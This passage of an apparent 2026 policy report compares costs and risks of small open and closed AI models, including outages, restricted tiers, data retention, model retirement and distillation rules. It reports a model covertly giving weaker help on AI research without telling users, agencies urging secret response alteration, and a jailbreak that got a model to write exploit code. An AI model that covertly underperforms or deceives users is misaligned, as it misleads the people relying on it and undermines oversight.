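$50 × 1,000,000 / (86,400 × *r* × *u*) ≈ $579 / (*r* × *u*)

Suppose *r* is 2,000, an invented figure for a small model answering many queries at once. A GPU that is always busy then produces a million tokens for $0.29, less than Haiku 5.5's output price of $0.50. If it is busy only 40 hours a week, the cost rises to $1.22. The GPU matches Haiku's price if it is busy about 58% of the time, and Fable 5.2's $40 if it is busy less than 1% of the time.

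Customers can reduce idle time by switching off rented GPUs at night or using a hosting company that shares hardware among customers. A company that buys its own hardware can't do either so easily. If the hardware costs *K*, upkeep and electricity cost *m* a month, and the closed model would have cost *b* a month, the purchase pays for itself after

*K* / (*b* − *m*) months

A hypothetical machine that costs $30,000 to buy and $500 a month to run would pay for itself in about seven months if it replaced $5,000 of monthly spending on Fable 5.2. The same tokens would cost $62.50 a month from Haiku 5.5, whose input and output prices are both one eightieth of Fable's. If Haiku can do the work, the machine never pays for itself, because running it costs eight times as much as using Haiku.

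These calculations assume equal token counts, but small models often need long traces to reach high accuracy. The 110,000 output tokens that Qwen3.8 27B averaged on the Intelligence Index would cost 5.5 cents even at Haiku's output price, 20 times as much as the example query. If a small model costs half as much per token as Haiku but writes four times as many tokens, its output costs twice as much. A developer can limit the length of the traces by choosing a teacher that writes short solutions, as Shmidman and colleagues showed when they compared gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1.

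### Sending hard queries to a closed model

A customer doesn't have to use one model for everything. The small model can try each query first, and the closed model can take the ones it fails. If a verifier rejects a share *e* of the small model's answers, the average cost of a query is

*c*_open + *e* × *c*_closed

ignoring the cost of checking, which is tiny for something like a seating puzzle.

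In the first example, the open model was right 93% of the time and could not break even if each error cost $3. Suppose a perfect verifier passes the 7% of queries it gets wrong to the closed model, which solves half of them. The average query then costs 0.85 cents, and accuracy is 96.5%, higher than the closed model's 95%. Including the cost of errors, the customer saves 8.65 cents per query and breaks even after 58,000 queries.

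Structured reasoning suits this arrangement because a program can often check the answer. Without a reliable verifier, the customer has to predict which queries the small model will get wrong, and any unnoticed error costs the full *L*.

However, Haiku 5.5 can also be the first model to try each query, with no training cost. Suppose Haiku fails on 20% of queries, a trained open model with the same running cost fails on 7%, and Fable 5.2 handles the failures in both cases. Each query that doesn't reach Fable saves 21.6 cents, so the trained model saves an average of 2.8 cents per query compared with Haiku and recovers $5,000 after 178,000 queries. Replacing Haiku with a free model of equal accuracy would take 1.9 million queries to recover the same amount, more than ten times as many.

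### How falling prices limit the savings

A custom model saves less if closed models soon become cheaper. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. For example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents (Roodman and Bye, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

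Suppose a customer has one fixed task, a constant number of queries and a current annual bill of *B*. If the price falls steadily by a factor of 13 each year, all future spending on the task adds up to

∫₀^∞ *B* × 13^(−*t*) d*t* = *B* / ln 13 ≈ 0.39*B*

Even if a custom model costs nothing to run, it can save at most 39% of today's annual bill. To justify an *F* of $5,000, the customer therefore needs a current annual bill of at least $12,800, which means 59,000 example queries a year on Fable 5.2 or 4.7 million on Haiku 5.5. If training the custom model takes six months, the maximum saving falls to 11% of today's annual bill.

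In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) draws on Epoch's estimate to argue that open models threaten closed ones less than they appear to, because the cost of any given level of performance from frontier developers is also falling quickly. That is a good argument against investing heavily in a custom model to save money on a simple task. It is weaker against small open models in general, since they are improving quickly too and a customer can replace an old one with a new one.

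The 13-fold figure is an average. Roodman and Bye report that prices fall 75-fold per year when models first reach a level of performance, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. They also found rates of 7- to 10-fold on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. Other researchers used different methods and got very different results. The table shows what each rate would imply if it stayed constant.

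| What the estimate measures | Fall per year | All future spending, in years of today's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score (Epoch AI) | 13-fold | 0.39 |
| The same, two years after models first reach it | 4.7-fold | 0.65 |
| Cost of a correct answer on AIME 2024 | 3.2-fold | 0.85 |
| List price per token, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold | 2.0 |
| List price per token of the same model | 1.07-fold | 14 |

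The AIME figure is from an earlier study cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), and the last two are from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which collected 21,024 list prices. Zhu found that existing models' prices barely change and that nearly all the decline comes from new models that offer more capability at a similar price. The decline came in steps, with half of it in February and September 2025 and none between January and July 2026. The estimate is uncertain, as its 95% confidence interval would put total future spending between 1.1 and 9 times today's annual bill.

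Epoch's measure is closer to what a customer with a fixed task needs, because it follows the cheapest model that can do the task and accounts for how many tokens it uses. Zhu's main index covers the whole range of models and measures the price per token. When Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task, the data didn't establish a decline, but they included too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's result.

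The limit of 0.39 also depends on the customer's behavior. A customer who stays with one closed model gets almost none of the decline, as the last row of the table shows. Getting all of it requires repeatedly switching to the cheapest adequate model and paying to test each one. If the number of queries doubles every year, future spending rises from 0.39 to 0.53 of today's bill. Spending may not fall at all if customers keep choosing the newest and largest models. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen for this reason, even though the price of a given level of performance had fallen.

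Prices also don't always fall smoothly. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, noted that the price of Anthropic's cheapest line had risen with each generation, from $1.25 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Haiku to $4 and then $5. Anthropic then cut the price tenfold with Haiku 5.5. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies are making large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the decline in prices. If so, prices could fall more slowly or even rise when the companies need to make a profit.

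Savings from better accuracy don't shrink when closed models' token prices fall. If a custom model prevents errors that cost $3 each, it still saves $3 for every error it prevents. The savings last until a closed model becomes equally accurate on the task.

### Why buyers use open models less than prices suggest

Open models are used much less than their prices would suggest. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one interface. Closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens, although they cost about six times as much as open models on average. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving users from closed models to open ones that were both cheaper and better on benchmarks would cut average prices by more than 70%. Zhu cites a study by Demirer and colleagues that found wide price differences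 between comparably capable models on OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service.

On OpenRouter, hosting companies run the open models and a developer can switch by changing a model's name, so the costs of idle hardware and training can't explain this pattern. Some developers may not have tested the alternatives, or may trust a familiar company more. Others may have good reasons that aren't reflected in benchmark scores. In the first example, a model that cost a tenth as much to run was more expensive overall because it was just two points less accurate. Two models with the same benchmark score can easily differ by that much on a customer's own task.

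OpenRouter's figures also don't represent the whole market well. They leave out companies that run open models on their own machines, which understates open models' share, and companies that buy directly from closed developers, which has the opposite effect. The figures are from 2025, before Haiku's price fell tenfold and the current small open models came out, so the price gap and market shares may have changed.

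## What do users risk by depending on a closed model?

Customers of a closed model can lose access to it or find that it has changed, and they have no copy of their own to use instead. In June 2026 a government order made two of the most capable models unavailable for 18 days. Nobody can take back an open model that a user has already downloaded, but its users still depend on other companies for new versions, chips and often hosting.

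### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department issued the order under its powers over exports.

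The dispute was about Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including the open model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order took Fable away from its customers, but anyone could still download Kimi and use it to write the same code. This account comes from Anthropic, which also says the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

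Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Bove (2026) reported its return the next day in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The damage was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been available to customers for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed online. A customer with a fallback model loses only the difference in performance between the two. If a company sends 1,000 queries a day, its fallback is five percentage points less accurate, and each error costs $3, it would lose $150 a day, or $2,700 over 18 days. A company that had spent a year adapting its software to one model and had no tested alternative could lose far more.

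The legal precedent may matter more than the outage. Export controls normally govern transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply them to the mere use of a model. If the government can do this, it could in principle cut off the foreign customers of any American closed model.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

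Ten days before the order against Anthropic, the White House had set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly creates no licensing requirement (HSF Kramer, 2026). Even so, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request. About 20 companies, all approved by the government, had access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Everyone else had to wait until 9 July (Engadget, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*).

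OpenAI complied, but it wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them.

People disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). Adam Conner argues the opposite in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. He argues that developers can hardly treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review.

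The administration had still not published the framework in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covers. Customers therefore can't predict which releases the government will delay. The delay for GPT-5.6 lasted only 13 days, though, so it did little harm to anyone who could keep using an older model.

### Restricted tiers

Some customers never get the full version of a closed model. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it again made only Fable available to everyone. Organisations must apply for Mythos and show that they do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

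Most users lose little from this restriction. In Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific computing tasks. The restriction matters much more to security researchers, because Fable's safeguards block many requests about software flaws. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin of safety.

Access can also depend on location. In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, while foreign partners had to wait. An earlier expansion of the partner programme added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries but still left out most of the world.

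Developers have good reason to use such tiers, because a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Vetting customers is one way to help defenders without helping attackers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer vet everyone who uses it.

### Changes in behaviour and price

A closed model can change while its name stays the same. Fable 5's documentation disclosed that the model would detect requests related to developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Two days after the release, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) noted that Anthropic had apologised after an outcry and promised to make the restriction visible. Anthropic kept the restriction itself. A researcher who compared Fable 5 with an open model on frontier model development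 during those two days might have measured the restriction instead of the model's ability.

Anthropic changed the service again, this time openly, when it added a classifier before Fable's return. The classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked ones. A company that tested Fable on 10 June was therefore using a somewhat different product in July.

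Customers can look for silent changes by running the same test questions at regular intervals. But small changes are hard to detect. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, and the two runs are treated as independent samples, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

in 95% of comparisons. With 200 questions and 90% accuracy, that is 5.9 points. To make a two-point drop stand out, the customer needs about 1,700 questions, which would cost around $370 per check on Fable 5.2 if each were the size of the previous section's example query.

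Prices can change at short notice too. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic included it in subscriptions for one week, for up to half of each user's weekly limit. After that, subscribers had to buy usage credits to use it. Prices can also fall, as when Anthropic cut the price per token by a fifth between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

### Private data

Customers have to send a closed model the text of every query. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that consumer subscriptions already had a retention period, so the change affected businesses most. Anthropic says it doesn't train new models on the retained data, logs all human access, and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

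The developer's protections reduce the risk that stored data will be exposed, but thieves can still steal it, courts can demand it, and customers can't easily verify what happens on the developer's machines. A hospital whose rules forbid outside storage might be unable to use the model.

Anthropic is working on an alternative that runs automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until it is available, some approved cybersecurity customers whose agreements already said Anthropic would retain none of their data can keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2.

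A small open model running on the customer's own machine avoids the problem because the text stays on that machine. This advantage disappears if a hosting company runs the model, because that company also receives every query.

### Retired models and science

Developers regularly retire old closed models, and researchers then can't repeat experiments that used them. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem in 5,242 biomedical papers. It counts each model used in a paper separately, for a total of 8,931 uses. Closed models with known versions made up 77.7% of these uses, and open-weight models made up 12.2%. The rest were products such as Microsoft Copilot, whose users can't tell which model version they are using.

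In 41.6% of all uses, the developer had already retired the model when the paper appeared or had set a retirement date within two years of publication. That figure includes open models, which have no retirement date. Among closed models with known versions, the share was about 54%. The table shows some of the most used models.

| Model | Retirement date | Papers | Papers published after retirement |
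|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23 October 2026 | 2,466 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 23 October 2026 | 1,256 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | none | 193 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 | 172 | 57 |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | 170 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 September 2025 | 101 | 43 |

The two-year limit understates the loss because it leaves out papers published more than two years before their model's retirement. Four models that OpenAI had scheduled for retirement on 23 October 2026 account for about 3,900 uses, or 44% of the total. Wolfrath and colleagues also excluded papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude" in the abstract. If the full text of such a paper doesn't give the version either, nobody can repeat its experiment exactly.

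Retiring a model harms some studies more than others. If a paper found that GPT-4 could answer certain medical questions, a newer model can probably answer them too, and few doctors will care about the exact score. The harm is greater when researchers used the model as an instrument, such as to sort thousands of patient records, because others can no longer check whether its errors affected the result. Wolfrath and colleagues took this risk when they used a version of GPT-4o to read the 61,077 abstracts in their search. When two people checked 50 abstracts, the model was 96.2% accurate.

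Retiring a model can leave an error in earlier research unresolved. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers audited their own earlier work, which had blamed certain models for failed runs. They concluded that the more likely cause was their own software, which timed out after 60 seconds and recorded slow answers as connection failures. They couldn't confirm this by reproducing the failure because those models were gone. Ten of the fifteen models named in the original study had disappeared by mid-July.

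Retired models are only part of the problem. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to repeat software engineering studies from two 2024 conferences. Of 69 papers that used OpenAI models, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five of those were complete enough to run. They ran these five several times and checked whether the published results fell within the likely range estimated from the new runs. They couldn't fully reproduce any of the five, although two seemed partly reproducible.

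Most of the 69 papers thus failed because of missing or unusable materials, which open weights wouldn't have fixed. Five studies are also too few to show how often closed models cause failures. Other things could also have caused them, since language models give varying answers even when nobody has changed them, and the researchers had to repair some of the old code. But *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) points out that with closed models in particular, researchers can't control or recreate the exact state of the model they used. Even a careful team that publishes all its code can't prevent this.

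Wolfrath and colleagues recommend that journals require papers to state the exact version of every model used, and that researchers prefer open models and archive the weights when a result must stay reproducible for years. Archiving keeps the model available, which users of a closed model cannot ensure because they do not have its weights. Reproducing an archived model's answers still requires the same settings and software, since batch size, for example, affected s1's results.

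### Who is priced or shut out

Price keeps people from using the strongest closed models but hardly limits access to the cheap ones. At November 2026 prices, 1,000 example queries a month cost $216 on Fable 5.2 and $2.70 on Haiku 5.5. For a teacher in a poorer country who earns $300 a month (an invented figure), Fable would take 72% of a month's salary and Haiku less than 1%. Open models aren't free either, since a laptop that can run a small one costs such a teacher several months' pay. But open weights let a school share one machine and use it without an internet connection.

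Universities often have limited hardware. *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (Walsh, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2025) compared open and closed models for grading students' short answers, using an open model small enough to train on one graphics card. The table shows the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly awarded points.

| Model and training | F1 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (closed), no fine-tuning | 0.68 |
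| GPT-4o-mini, 148 examples | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (open), no fine-tuning | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, 148 examples | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, with 1,000 synthetic examples added | 0.65 |

OpenAI doesn't let customers download the models they fine-tune, so a grading system built on one can't be moved elsewhere. For this reason, Walsh and colleagues considered the open model a viable alternative, even though the closed one was better and needed fewer examples. The 1,000 synthetic training examples cost 45 cents and came from a closed Google model, so the team still needed a closed service for training, though not for grading. Both models are now old. The open one took 40 to 50 hours to run the tests on the university's hardware.

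Users who can afford a closed model may still be unable to get access to it. A small firm was unlikely to be among the 20 or so companies with early access to GPT-5.6, and may find it harder than a large one to pass the vetting for Mythos. Public bodies outside the United States also risk losing a service they depend on, since the June order showed that a foreign government can interrupt it. For a tax office or a hospital, a weaker model that nobody can switch off may be worth more than a stronger one that becomes unavailable for 18 days.

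### Why many users still choose closed models

For many users the risks are worth taking. Small open models remain far behind the best closed ones on broad tests, and on a hard task that gap can matter more than an occasional interruption in service. Users of closed services also don't need their own hardware or specialist staff to run the model. Biomedical researchers used closed models with known versions six times as often as open ones, even though they have good reason to want a permanent copy of their model.

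Customers of a closed service also benefit from the developer's work on safety. Anthropic doubled its staff working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, and it took less than three weeks to fix the weakness that Amazon found. Someone who runs an open model has to find and fix such weaknesses alone. Developers also often give notice before they retire a model. Anthropic has said it will keep Fable 5.2 available until at least 9 November 2027, which gives customers a year to plan.

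A customer can reduce the risks without giving up the closed model. The simplest precaution is to keep a small open model, already tested on the same work, as a backup for when the closed one is unavailable. The backup only needs to be accurate enough to use for a few weeks.

### What users of open models still depend on

The strongest small open models currently come from a few Chinese companies, so users who want one depend on those companies. Users who can't or won't rely on them have alternatives, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the French company Mistral's Ministral models. A downloaded copy keeps working whatever happens to its developer, but the user needs the developer for improvements.

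Anyone who runs a model also depends on chips, and few companies make the advanced ones that handle many queries at once. Users who rent hardware or use a hosting company can lose the service, much as Fable's customers did, if the company fails, drops an unpopular model or receives a government order. But they can take the same weights to another company if they kept a copy or can still download one.

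Governments have some power over open models, but less than they have over closed ones. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US government only a narrow path to regulating open models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but holds that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. Chip suppliers and hosting companies are plausible chokepoints, so a user who runs a model on a laptop is safer from such controls than one who rents a server.

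Finally, a developer doesn't have to publish its next model. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B openly in December 2026, but it could keep the successor closed or attach stricter terms, as Moonshot did for large companies that sell access to Kimi K3. Users would still have Qwen4, which may be enough for a fixed task, but they would soon fall behind on harder work because small models improve so quickly.

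## Who may train on a closed model's outputs?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from training competing models on their models' outputs, while the licenses of the main open models allow it. A small American developer may therefore train a competing model on the outputs of a Chinese open model but not on those of an American closed one. The bans are contract terms, so they bind only those who accept them. It is unsettled whether anyone owns the copyright in a model's outputs.

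### Terms and licenses

OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Under them, customers may not use OpenAI's models or their outputs to make, select or supply training material for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own. The ban covers training problems, grading criteria, scores used as rewards, and data filtering, as well as worked solutions. It applies even to people who do this work for someone else and never train a model. Research, software development and benchmarking are still allowed within these limits.

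The word "substitutes" matters a lot for small models, because people often train one to stop paying for a closed model to do the same work. If a company trains a small model on GPT's solutions to seating puzzles so it can close its OpenAI account, the small model is arguably a substitute, though only for that task. Using a closed model for a minor step could also break the rules. Li, Cao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rate the difficulty of their problems, and a developer who did that today would be selecting training tasks with an OpenAI model.

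Business customers also sign a services agreement. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI prohibits using outputs to develop competing models "except for a Permitted Exception". OpenAI's older *Business terms* describe two exceptions. Customers could train models that classify or organise data, provided they didn't distribute those models, and could fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that OpenAI also offers companies tools for distillation. However, customers can't download the OpenAI models they fine-tune.

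Anthropic bars consumers from using Claude to develop competing products, including to train "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Its commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, are narrower. They prohibit customers from training competing models without Anthropic's approval or helping anyone else do so. Google's terms for the Gemini API also forbid developing models that compete with the service.

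The table compares these terms with the licenses of several open models.

| Model or service | Terms or license | Training a competing model on its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, through OpenAI | usage policies and services agreement | forbidden, with exceptions |
| Claude, commercial use | commercial terms | forbidden without Anthropic's approval |
| Gemini API | Google's API terms | forbidden |
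| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | expressly allowed |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | allowed |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | allowed |
| Kimi K2.5 | modified MIT | allowed |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses place no conditions on a model's outputs. Moonshot's modified MIT license adds conditions for very large businesses. OpenAI releases gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, so anyone may train on its outputs, but OpenAI doesn't allow this for the stronger models it sells. A developer who uses an open model through a hosting company also needs to check that company's terms.

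### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

If a customer trains a competing model on Claude's answers, Anthropic can close the account and claim damages for breach of contract. If the customer instead publishes the answers and a stranger trains on them, the customer may have broken the agreement, but Anthropic has no contract with the stranger. A copyright in the answers would give Anthropic a claim against both, because copyright restricts copying by anyone.

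US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. A reasoning trace that a model writes by itself therefore probably has no copyright owner in the United States. A person who edits or arranges the text may own a copyright in their edits or arrangement. Other countries have different rules.

OpenAI transfers its rights in the output, "if any", to the customer, wording that allows for the possibility that it has none. The version of Anthropic's terms that ConductAtlas recorded uses the same words and makes the transfer conditional on the customer obeying the terms. A contract can limit what people do with their own property, so an OpenAI customer can own an answer and still not be free to train a competing model on it.

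OpenAI's agreement normally rules out claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but OpenAI can claim them from a customer who breaks the section containing the training ban. Even then, each side's total liability is capped at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, unless an exception such as wilful misconduct applies. The agreement also sends disputes to private arbitration, so courts may get few chances to decide whether such bans are enforceable.

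A provider has a stronger case for trade secret protection of hidden reasoning traces, because it tries to keep them secret. But a provider that sues must prove a link between its outputs and the competitor's abilities, which is hard, as *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, points out. The article adds that US authorities have trouble prosecuting people abroad under the computer fraud law.

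These rules also affect a developer who uses only an open model, if that model was trained on a closed model's outputs without permission. The developer has no contract with the closed provider and probably infringes no copyright. Trade secret law can still apply if the developer knew, or should have known, that someone obtained a secret improperly, but the provider would have to trace its secret through two rounds of training.

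### Why providers hide reasoning traces

OpenAI shows users a summary of a model's reasoning and withholds the full trace. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) says the trace is valuable training material because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes an experiment on how much full reasoning traces help in training a student model. The design and scores appear in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). A teacher model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one student model, one on the summaries that users see and the other on the full traces. Both copies also received a small amount of reinforcement learning.

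The two tests measured cybersecurity skills. One of them, ExploitBench, tests how far a model can exploit known flaws in browsers and other programs. The token limit is the most output the student could use, measured in weighted tokens.

| Test | Stage | Token limit | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before reinforcement learning | highest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
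| ExploitBench | after | about 520,000 (highest) | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | after | about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | before reinforcement learning | highest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | after | about 520,000 (highest) | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on full traces did better on both tests when it had plenty of tokens but worse when it had few, probably because it had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. Reinforcement learning widened its lead on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8 points but narrowed it on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 to 7.8, so it's unclear whether the advantage would last through a longer run.

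This test is fairer than most comparisons of teachers because it starts from the same student. But full traces are longer than summaries, so some of the gain may come from the extra text. The results also cover only one student model, though OpenAI says it will try other students and training procedures. A student trained on an open model's traces would be a useful addition, because developers who can't get Astra's traces can still use an open model's. In mathematics, Allouah and colleagues found that training a student on a small open model's traces worked about as well as training it on closed models' summaries.

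OpenAI describes hiding traces as a safety measure, because a student model may learn to exploit software flaws without acquiring the teacher's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same argument, as does Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses the Chinese developer Zhipu of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models.

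Some independent evidence supports this concern. Ren and colleagues found that training on mathematical traces alone made student models more likely to answer harmful requests. But those traces came from an open model, so hiding closed models' traces wouldn't have prevented the problem. Safety also can't justify all of OpenAI's ban, which covers a competing puzzle solver as well as a model that attacks browsers. The reason for banning the puzzle solver is more likely commercial.

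Hiding traces has not fully stopped the transfer of capability from closed models, but Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their newer defences have greatly reduced it. Anthropic estimates that the amount of harvested data fell by 90 to 99%. In OpenAI's tests, the average success rate of one kind of extraction attempt fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What users lose

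Customers pay for the tokens in a reasoning trace even when they can't read them. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that they most need to read them when a model works on its own for a long time. A trace isn't always a reliable account of what the model is doing, but it often shows the first sign that something is going wrong. Someone who reads in the trace that an agent plans to delete the wrong files can stop it in time, whereas a summary may mention the plan too late or leave it out.

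The defences also cause extra work for developers. With OpenAI's newer models, if a developer's software edits an earlier part of a conversation, for instance by shortening a long tool result, the service discards the reasoning that came after it. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes more time and money and can produce a worse answer. OpenAI recommends that developers only add to the end of a conversation, and it offers its own tool for compressing long ones.

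Legitimate requests sometimes get blocked too. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic puts its rate of wrongly blocked requests below 0.1% and acknowledges that it charges for blocked requests. Even a low rate can mean that most blocked requests are legitimate. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt. A million requests would then include 100 attempts, and a false positive rate of 0.1% would block about 1,000 legitimate requests. OpenAI's November report gives no false positive rate.

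### Enforcement and legislation in 2026

The public campaign against unauthorised distillation began in February, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of harvesting answers from Claude. Anthropic said it had identified them from network addresses, request data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress. Google reported an attempt to distil Gemini using more than 100,000 requests and called it intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

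In an April memo quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of coordinated campaigns that "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". 虎嗅网 reported in July that a later White House memorandum formally classified such foreign campaigns as a threat to national security.

On 21 July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers whose models relied on "theft", and said the government was finding "watermarks" of US models in many Chinese ones. The next day Kratsios said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Claude Fable. A watermark could show that a model had trained on another model's text, but not how its developer got the text or how much the text improved the model. The developer might have collected it from the public web, where AI-written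 text is common.

In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly advised AI companies to share intelligence and to alter a model's responses when they suspect malicious distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Altered responses could harm customers who are wrongly suspected, particularly if nobody tells them. Anthropic had tried something similar in June, when it had Fable 5 secretly give less effective help with some AI research. The company apologised within days.

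China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September. It said they had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique. Three weeks later OpenAI disclosed another campaign to extract its models' reasoning, and attributed the campaign mainly to people connected with Moonshot.

Congress has moved more slowly. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would use export controls and sanctions to discourage distillation by foreign companies. 虎嗅网 reported in July that the House of Representatives had passed it. It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the federal government to pass it. In October, members of both parties introduced a milder bill that would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance for companies on countering distillation, according to *Bipartisan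 bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI supports legislation that would let the government identify and sanction foreign actors who extract capabilities from US models.

### Punishing fraud without banning the technique

The case for sanctions is strongest when it rests on fraud. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the United States should punish developers who use deception on an industrial scale, but should not punish distillation itself. A ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. It would also protect two or three leading companies while harming every other developer. Fedasiuk believes existing law is sufficient for sanctions but expects them only to slow Chinese progress.

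Lambert also separates distillation from abuse of access, and is more worried about the harm enforcement could do. *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, calls distillation standard practice and the use of closed models for it a longstanding grey area. The fully open Olmo models were trained on outputs from a mix of open and closed models, and much of the training data for Nvidia's Nemotron came from Chinese open models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk replied that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

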